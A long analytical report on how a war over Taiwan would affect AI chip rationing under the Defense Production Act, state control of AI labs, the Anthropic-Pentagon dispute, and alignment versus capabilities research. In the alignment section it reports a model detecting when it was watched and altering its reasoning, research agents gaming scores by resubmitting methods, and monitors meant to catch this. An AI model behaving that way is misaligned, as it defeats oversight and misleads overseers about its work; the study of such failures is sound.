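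The government would need an allocation order to take the rest of a private cluster. The eCFR's *Types of allocation orders* lists three types. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, so a cloud company might have to keep a fifth of its chips free. A directive requires a company to take or stop a particular action, such as switching a cluster from training a new model to analysing satellite images. An allotment sets the maximum quantity that may go to a specific defence use. Companies must comply with every allocation order, according to the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, and the exception for things they keep for their own use appears only in the rules for rated orders.

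No court has decided whether the government may redirect a private AI cluster in this way. The government's lawyers could point out that the Act mentions "facilities" and lets the president attach conditions. The lab's lawyers could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which American courts are sceptical when the executive uses unclear wording to claim vast powers. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein adds that agencies think they can make companies accept contracts for products the companies don't normally supply, while James Baker, a former military appeals judge, thinks the text doesn't go that far.

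The defence secretary threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic. A lab that received an order would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, because defying it is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. During a war, judges would probably give the president more latitude than in a peacetime contract dispute.

### Earlier rationing

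Baker found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, probably because it has rarely needed to. The military buys a small share of most goods, so moving to the front of the queue gets it what it wants and leaves plenty for everyone else. The threat of using the power can also be enough to make companies cooperate. A severe chip shortage would be different, because the government's own orders could exceed the supply.

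The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, although Congress may not approve it. At an assumed $60,000 per chip, including its share of the server, building and power supply, the money would pay for about 770,000 chips, or 13 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. If deliveries fell to a tenth of that forecast, or 590,000 chips, the Pentagon's order alone would take all of them and still be 180,000 short.

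Queue-jumping broke down this way in 1942, when military buyers gave top priority to so many orders that a high rating no longer guaranteed any metal. The War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, announced the Controlled Materials Plan that November and had it fully in force by July 1943. Every quarter the board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided it among the army, the navy, civilian supply and other claimants. Each claimant divided its share among its contractors, who passed some on to their suppliers. The government also stopped some production outright. American carmakers built more than three million cars in 1941, but after February 1942 they built almost none for civilians until the war was nearly over.

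The three metals went into nearly every weapon, so a board that controlled them could control most of industry. AI chips are a similar bottleneck for AI. But the board was allocating new metal, while a wartime chip authority would mostly be reallocating chips already in use. That could be easier in practice, because a cloud company can reassign a chip to another customer within hours and return it later, though the legal obstacles that protect a lab's own cluster could make it harder.

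During the Korean War, the government brought back a version of the plan for the same three metals in July 1951 and kept it for about two years. In the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Congress gave the effort at least $11 billion, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handled much of it, acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff. A chip authority would have the same problem, because most of the people who could tell whether an agency that asked for 50,000 chips needed only 5,000 work for the companies it would be rationing.

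The government's use of the Act in 2026 has been much milder, even during the war with Iran. An April analysis found that the campaign might have used up more than half of the American stock of four important munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In June, President Trump responded by invoking the Act's section on voluntary agreements, which lets companies and the government plan production together. For fuel, he issued five determinations on 20 April, one of them on petroleum. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* describes these as a way to offer loans, purchases and other incentives; they did not ration anything. In October the Act's money was still going to energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense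 Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

One possible exception is an Energy Department order to restart oil production at the Sable Offshore pipeline in California. The Congressional Record's *Defense Production Act* index for 2026 lists a March House speech about the order, which suggests that the order relied on the Act. If it did, the government was telling a company what to do with its own facility, which is similar to directing how a lab uses its cluster.

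The Iran war suggests that Washington would try spending and voluntary agreements before rationing, but it is weak evidence of how the government would handle a chip shortage. Missiles have hardly any civilian buyers, so the government didn't have to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Nearly all AI chips go to private companies, and more spending can't produce many more chips while Taiwan is cut off.

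### Whether the powers would still be in force

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The president signed a stopgap spending law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). It extended the powers to 11 December, when they will expire unless Congress renews them again (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*).

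The Defense Production Act last lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that a few parts of the Act never expire, including the section on voluntary agreements. If a war began during a lapse, the government could therefore still bring cloud companies together to share chips, but it could not issue new orders to force them. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950 and would probably act within days of an attack.

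A longer renewal is harder to predict. The DPA Modernization Act would extend the powers to September 2031, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. Its sponsor, Warren Davidson, also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. By August the Senate had no matching bill. The defence bill's future became uncertain after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

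The Modernization Act would also limit the use of Title I powers to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A war over Taiwan would easily justify declaring a national emergency, so this would change little. A time limit would matter more. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the government could control a material's general distribution in the civilian market for one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days. If Taiwan's factories were destroyed, the shortage would probably last several years. After 18 months the government could still have its orders filled first, but it would need a new law to keep rationing chips among civilian users.

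### What China could do

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, lets the authorities requisition equipment, premises and supplies from companies and individuals once the legislature has decided on mobilization and the president has ordered it. Owners must comply, but they are entitled to get their property back afterwards and to be compensated for losses. The wording is broad enough to cover a data centre. China has not declared a national mobilization since the law took effect, so its use for computing power is as untested as that of the American Act.

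Beijing might not need formal legal powers to redirect chips and computing power. State investors are among the largest shareholders in SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, and in 2025 regulators pressed technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. Without any public order, officials could tell SMIC whose chips to make first and tell Alibaba or ByteDance to lend computing power to the military. Such informal pressure would be especially useful in a quarantine, because declaring a national mobilization would contradict Beijing's claim that it was only enforcing the law.

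A Chinese company would find it harder than an American one to resist a requisition in court. But Beijing can only allocate the chips it can reach, which would probably exclude those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Owners of smuggled chips may also not have disclosed how many they have. Training a large model works best with many similar chips in one place, but the remaining chips are of different makes and spread among several companies. Scattered chips are more useful for inference, so requisitions from many owners would help the Chinese military run existing models more than they would help a lab train a new one.

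### Who would decide between the claims

The United States has no equivalent of the War Production Board. The secretaries of defence, energy and homeland security each decide which programmes deserve priority, and the Commerce Department settles conflicts over industrial goods. The Energy Department controls the allocation of electricity, which data centres also need, and the health department controls medical resources. The Act's interagency committee mainly writes reports, and no president has ever filled the post of executive director that Congress created for it in 2009. The Modernization Act would give that job to the White House budget director. Without such a coordinator, serious disputes would probably go to the president and his national security adviser.

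The table shows how the main claims might fare. The rankings are inferences from the rules and from the departments' interests.

| Claim on chips | Likely sponsor | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and military planning | Defense Department | First, with DX ratings for the most urgent programmes |
| Intelligence, such as sorting satellite images | Defense Department and the intelligence agencies | Close behind weapons |
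| Cyber defence | Homeland Security and the Defense Department | High, and higher after a serious attack |
| Hospitals and banks | Health department for hospitals, Homeland Security for banks | Enough to keep essential services running |
| Commercial AI for businesses and consumers | None | Last, except where it supports another claim |
| Training new frontier models | Defense or Energy Department, if either adopts it | Anywhere from near the top to last |

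Weapons makers, hospitals, banks and AI companies mostly need different chips, which limits competition between them for the remaining ones. Missiles and drones mostly carry small, cheap processors rather than the large chips used in data centres. Hospitals and banks need ordinary servers more than AI chips. Weapons makers and AI companies would compete more directly for new production, because a factory in Arizona can use the same wafers to make chips for either group.

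Frontier training is the hardest use of chips to prioritize. It occupies a huge number of them for months and produces nothing usable until the end, while the same chips could be used to find targets or repair software immediately. A government that expected a short war would have good reason to take chips from the labs, but if it believed the next model could decide the war, it would give the labs more chips, taken from those that now run advertising and shopping sites.

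In the earlier example, a two-year cut-off set compute back by 1.8 years. A lab that also lost half its share of the country's chips would be 2.4 years behind its prewar trend, while a lab whose share the government doubled would be 1.2 years behind. How much the war slowed frontier AI would therefore depend partly on whether officials saw training as a weapons programme or as a non-essential commercial activity.

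## Whether governments would take over the AI labs

A government that rationed chips during a war over Taiwan would strongly influence how fast each lab could work. It might also want to decide what the labs built and who could use it. Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or direct management of a company, would be the most extreme way to do this. A government can get much of the same control without owning the labs, and the American government tried several ways of doing so in 2026.

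### From a contract to ownership

The loosest arrangement is an ordinary contract. A government agency pays for access to a finished model, while the lab chooses what to train next, publishes what it likes and may prohibit some uses.

Under soft nationalization, a government controls a private lab's main decisions through contracts, orders and security rules, without owning the lab. Officials might work inside the lab, approve or reject large training runs, and restrict who can handle the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Each step can look like a routine security measure, so a lab could lose most of its independence without anyone announcing a takeover.

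A government can own part of a company without gaining much control over it. The US government's 2025 purchase of a stake in Intel did not include a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent, while Anthropic has reportedly held no such talks. A stake without voting rights would not change a lab's goals, but it might make officials reluctant to slow down a company whose profits the government shared.

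The table outlines what each form of control would probably change inside an American lab. The entries are inferences from the law and earlier wars.

| Form of control | Who sets the goals | Who sees the results | Who may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The lab | The lab, its customers and readers of its papers | Anyone |
| Soft nationalization | The lab, subject to official approval | Officials and staff with security clearance; the public sees less | Anyone, but leavers must keep secrets and may not be able to join a foreign lab |
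| Temporary seizure | A manager whom the government appoints | Whoever the government chooses | Most staff, unless wartime rules restrict changes of job |
| State ownership or a state project | The government | People who need the information for their work | Most staff, but they may have no other frontier lab to join |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon accepted those terms at first, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that within 180 days all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

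On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company gave way by that Friday. The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, quoted by WFMD, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operated "without human involvement". If that was true, the two sides were arguing mainly about who had the right to set the limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think-tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

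Anthropic refused, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel it. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that such a label was hard to reconcile with the threat of compulsion, which assumed that the military could not do without Claude.

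Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the first law applied only to adversaries engaged in sabotage or subversion, not to a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making an example of Anthropic for publicly criticising the government.

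The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the court that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

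The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

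If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon could apply it to other labs. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, partly for safety. Under the majority's reading of the law, this training could count as a supply-chain risk whenever it stops the military from using a model as it wishes.

The case also suggests how judges might behave in a larger war. In April, while American forces were fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That was a temporary decision by three judges, and the Californian judge ruled against the government during the same period. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would apply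 with more force if the United States were losing ships in a war over Taiwan.

The Pentagon could not give up Claude at once. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbade using its software for weapons development and battlefield management, a wider ban than the two limits most accounts describe.

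### Whether a lab must retrain a model on demand

No court has decided whether the government can force a lab to retrain a model. Rozenshtein distinguishes this from the milder demand that a lab supply its existing model without contractual limits. The government could argue that this would be the same product on different terms, since the weights don't change. The lab could answer that the limits are part of its service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slightly stronger case on the milder demand because the Defense Production Act is broad.

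A demand to retrain a model would be harder to defend, because a model with different weights looks much more like a new product, and it is unclear whether the Act covers products a company has never made. But the government could argue that retraining is the development of a critical technology item, which the Act includes in its definition of services.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The government would have a better case against an AI lab than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act explicitly allows some compulsion, whereas the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that fills gaps in court procedure.

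A lab could also argue that its training choices are a form of speech, and that an order to remove a model's refusal to help with mass surveillance would force the lab to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that the constitution protects some decisions about what an algorithm shows people, but several justices doubted how widely that protection applies. Neither Anthropic ruling settles the question, because the Californian one concerned punishment for public criticism and the Washington one concerned the government's right to stop buying.

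Even a court order might not produce the model officials wanted. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines the Pentagon demanding a Claude that is just as intelligent but never refuses. The company replies that nobody can specify such a product, because researchers don't fully understand how a model's alignment and intelligence affect each other. A judge could order engineers to try, but would struggle to tell a sincere failure from a deliberate one.

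The government can more easily buy a compliant model from a competitor than force an unwilling lab to provide one. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. As long as several labs have models of similar quality, a lab that refuses loses its contracts without depriving the military of much. The government would be more tempted to use compulsion if a single lab were far ahead and unwilling to help.

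### What the June memorandum changes

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026 to get advanced AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or significantly alter an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

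Other clauses build up the state's own capacity. Officials had 90 days to plan how to give national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security facilities for future AI systems. They had 120 days to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help when needed, and to form voluntary security partnerships with companies. Under these partnerships, agencies can share intelligence about threats with a lab and help it vet its staff and protect its data centres. In a war, officials would have a list of experts to call on, and the partnerships would already have brought security officers into the labs.

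The ban on disabling systems could matter a great deal for safety. Suppose a lab discovers that a model it has delivered sometimes hides information from its users. With an ordinary customer, the lab can withdraw the model the same day. Under the memorandum, it would need official approval, and a commander in the middle of a battle might prefer a faulty system to none. The memorandum requires agencies to be able to monitor their AI systems and take corrective action, so the system could still be shut down, but the decision would no longer belong to the lab, whose staff know the system best.

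Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, thinks it leaves open whether the labs, the executive, the courts or Congress decide where the limits lie. Horowitz, who worked on military policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden than the White House admits, but questions whether people will trust this administration to respect legal limits on its power. EPIC, an American privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties.

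A week later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter saying that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the most advanced models, fell under export controls. The controls applied everywhere abroad and to all foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic then switched off access worldwide while its staff discussed with the Commerce Department how to restore it, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). A similar rule in wartime could also shut foreign researchers out of projects at the labs that employ them.

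### Takeovers in earlier wars

A wartime government could run the labs' data centres much as the United States ran its railways during the First World War. It could pool scattered chips for one large project while the owners kept their property. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, using authority Congress had granted the year before, when they could not clear the freight piling up on the way to eastern ports. The government ran the competing lines as one network, paid the companies a rent based on their recent earnings, and gave the railways back in March 1920.

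During the Second World War, the US government seized dozens of plants and mines, mostly to end labour disputes that threatened production. The existing managers often stayed on under an official's supervision, but in 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied the government over a union contract. A mine can keep producing coal under a new manager if the miners turn up, but an AI lab's progress depends heavily on a few researchers having good ideas.

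The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a new state programme rather than a seizure of existing companies. The army directed it, the government owned the main plants, and companies such as DuPont built and ran some of them under contract. A similar project for AI could hire researchers from the labs, but if Taiwan's exports had stopped, it could not buy enough new chips. It would have to take over the clusters that labs and cloud companies already had.

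The Supreme Court limited the president's power to seize businesses in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled against him, six to three, because no law authorised the order and Congress had declined to include such a power in a 1947 labour law. An undeclared war on another continent did not allow Truman to take private industry on his own authority. Justice Robert Jackson's influential opinion said that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress and weakest when he acts against its will.

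A president who seized a lab without a law authorising it would face the same objection. But Congress could pass such a law within days of a Chinese attack, and an older statute might already allow a seizure. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has approved for the armed forces. The section refers to articles and materials, so a lab would argue that it doesn't cover a research programme.

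Permanent ownership would also be expensive, because the constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* valued it at about $1.27 trillion at the end of that day, while a CNBC interviewer spoke of almost $2 trillion. A war might sharply reduce the company's value, but renting a company's data centres during the war would still cost far less than buying the company.

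These precedents suggest that the severity of the conflict would determine how much control Washington took over the labs. In a quarantine, it would probably add security rules and write stricter contracts. In a long blockade, officials could move into the labs and take control of large training runs, since each run would use chips that other agencies wanted. Seizing the labs or creating a single state project seems plausible mainly in a long war between the United States and China, if leaders came to believe that the next model could decide the war.

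### China's labs

China's leading labs are mostly private companies as well. Hedge fund founder Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, and Alibaba and ByteDance are commercial rivals. The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026) notes that the Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company. The listing has legal effects in the United States, but it is not evidence that Beijing chooses what Alibaba's researchers work on.

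Beijing has more ways to steer a company in peacetime than Washington does. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. Many private companies have Communist Party committees, and a state-backed investor holds 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Companies need regulators' approval before releasing a chatbot to the public. In 2025, the press reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports and could not travel freely. The largest Chinese labs may therefore already be closer to soft nationalization than any American lab, though their founders still appear to make most technical decisions.

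In a war, Chinese officials could make large changes at the country's AI labs without a new law or a formal takeover. DeepSeek and Alibaba have often released their models' weights, and officials could tell the labs to stop doing this. They could also tell the labs to move their best engineers to military work, or merge the labs. But the government has reasons to be careful. Competition between Chinese companies has helped the country stay close to the American frontier, and a crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 frightened investors so badly that leaders later spent years trying to reassure them.

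If Beijing did take control, outsiders might be slow to find out. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in open court, but no comparable public case involving a Chinese lab is known. American officials would have to guess how far the state had gone, and in a war they would probably assume it had taken full control. Chinese observers are already watching for signs of a takeover in Washington. The Fudan University analysis describes the June memorandum as drawing American labs closer to the security services, and predicts that other major countries will adjust their own policies in response. A takeover by either government could therefore give the other a reason to take over its own labs.

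### Whether state control would make AI safer

The best safety argument for state control may be that intelligence agencies know more than companies about stopping foreign spies. But agencies can share that knowledge without running the labs, as the June memorandum proposes. State projects also leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working on one of the most closely guarded programmes of the war.

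State control could also end the race between American labs. In the 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take fewer precautions when they have more competitors. In the simplest version, with maximum enmity and the capability parameter µ set at 1, four American labs and one Chinese lab would run an 80 percent risk of disaster, and merging the American labs into one would lower it to 50 percent. The true benefit could be smaller, because American labs presumably fear each other less than they fear a Chinese victory. Merging them would not reduce the rivalry between the two countries, and could intensify it if Beijing saw the merger as mobilization.

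Someone with authority over every lab could also order all of them to stop. Companies find it hard to stop alone, and some now ask for help. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases, while OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The plan would let the government stop the labs without owning them. In a war, officials would have strong reasons not to use that power, since they would be stopping their own side's project.

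Losing staff could make a takeover less effective and more dangerous. In an escalation imagined by jhallard, the government forces a lab to remove a model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior people resign within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers. Investors lose confidence, and the government rescues the company in return for board seats, which leaves it in control of a lab that has fallen behind. The scenario assumes that rival labs stay free of government control, so staff and customers have somewhere to go. In a war, the state might control all the labs, and patriotism might keep staff from resigning. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, but very few of his colleagues followed him.

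Secrecy would be harder to avoid, and classified work keeps out most independent researchers and many foreign employees. A secret programme can still take an extreme risk seriously. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists used known physics to calculate whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether an AI system will obey its operators, so AI developers depend more on outsiders to find what they have missed.

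The military's goals may also conflict with safety training. A lab might want its model to stop and question a suspicious order, while an army wants equipment that obeys. Commanders do have a strong interest in keeping systems under control, which is a goal stated in the June memorandum. But even if training a model to obey every instruction from its chain of command prevented loss of control, the people giving the instructions could still use it to cause harm.

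That danger grows as fewer people hold control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a few oligarchs should not own a technology it compares to a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both state control and state ownership, and regards such calls as a familiar reaction to every major technology. Voters can't easily remove private owners, but private owners can't arrest their critics, and as long as there are several of them, one can still refuse when another agrees. A government that controlled every frontier lab could use AI to watch its own citizens, with no company in a position to object.

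A government that took control of the AI labs might also keep it after the war. The US government returned the railways to their owners within 16 months of the 1918 armistice, because nobody in power saw the railways as a continuing threat. It kept control of nuclear technology after 1945, and Congress did not allow private companies to own reactors until 1954. If leaders believed after a war over Taiwan that AI had nearly decided it, they would be more likely to keep control of the labs than to return them.

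## Whether a chip shortage would hurt alignment or capabilities research more

Whoever controlled the AI labs during a war over Taiwan would have to divide a limited supply of chips among serving users, training new models and doing research. Much alignment research needs few chips, so a shortage could in principle hurt it less than capabilities research. But a lab short of chips might put serving customers and training its next model first, and leave safety researchers with whatever remained.

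### What capabilities research needs

The large training run that produces a new frontier model takes up a small part of a lab's spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs came to 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese lab Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, another Chinese lab. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide margins of error.

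A lab that lost much of its compute could therefore probably still complete a final training run if it gave up experiments, but this would hurt its later work. Researchers use experiments to find better methods and to check that ideas that work in a small model also work in a large one. Without them, a lab would have to risk its final run on ideas it had barely tested.

Better methods can make up for a smaller training run, at least for a while. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which expected the growth of training runs to resume. Labs that handed research to AI systems would still need chips. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a hypothetical leading lab that has automated its research uses only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run the AI researchers, but 35 percent for their experiments. Anthropic also lists chip fabrication among the limits that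 could hold back AI-driven research, as Tom's Hardware noted in June 2026.

### What alignment research needs

Theoretical work on alignment needs almost no compute. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations, needs more, but researchers can do a lot of it on open models small enough to run on a single chip. Universities could continue both during a shortage with the hardware they already own.

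It is less certain that the results would apply to the strongest models, because some troubling behaviour may appear only in those. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and altered its written reasoning to suit the study, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A model too weak to notice a test would be a poor substitute in such research. Researchers need the frontier model itself and enough chips to test it many times and sometimes retrain it, so they compete directly with customers and capabilities teams for chips. If labs released new models less often, though, researchers would have longer to study each one.

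### Alignment research by AI agents

AI agents can now do some alignment research with very little hardware. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and tried again. A monitor, also running on Claude, rejected any method that copied a stronger model's answers or used test questions. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly made the model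 worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scored 0.6 on a test and the trained one scored 0.8, the method closed half the gap to 1.0. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero for that failure if it brought no improvement on even one of the tests.

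For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods picked for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

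The work required very little compute. The agents produced 1,601 methods, which at half an hour each would occupy one H200 for about 800 hours. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is enough raw computing power to do the same work in about two seconds. The 800 hours exclude the scoring and the chips that ran Claude itself, which cost about $4 per agent per hour. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so even if a shortage made Claude ten times as expensive, an agent would cost less per hour than a person.

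*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how Anthropic had already tried something similar in April 2026 on a problem in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems smarter than their supervisors. Nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute, and recovered 97 percent of the performance gap on the task. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

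A shortage would hurt automated research more on harder problems. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. They warn that other failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that studying those could take many long, expensive runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. They also tested the agents' approach on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the result scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but each attempt meant retraining a frontier model, which takes far more hardware than retraining a small one.

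The agents' work also needs checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes. Much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to verify, so agents could produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. A lab would then deploy a dangerous model that it believed was safe. A wartime lab would be especially exposed to this risk, because agents could produce results easily while the people able to check them were busy with other work.

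### How labs divide their compute

Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of that spending, free users for at most another 7 percent, and training, research and internal use for at least 66 percent. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

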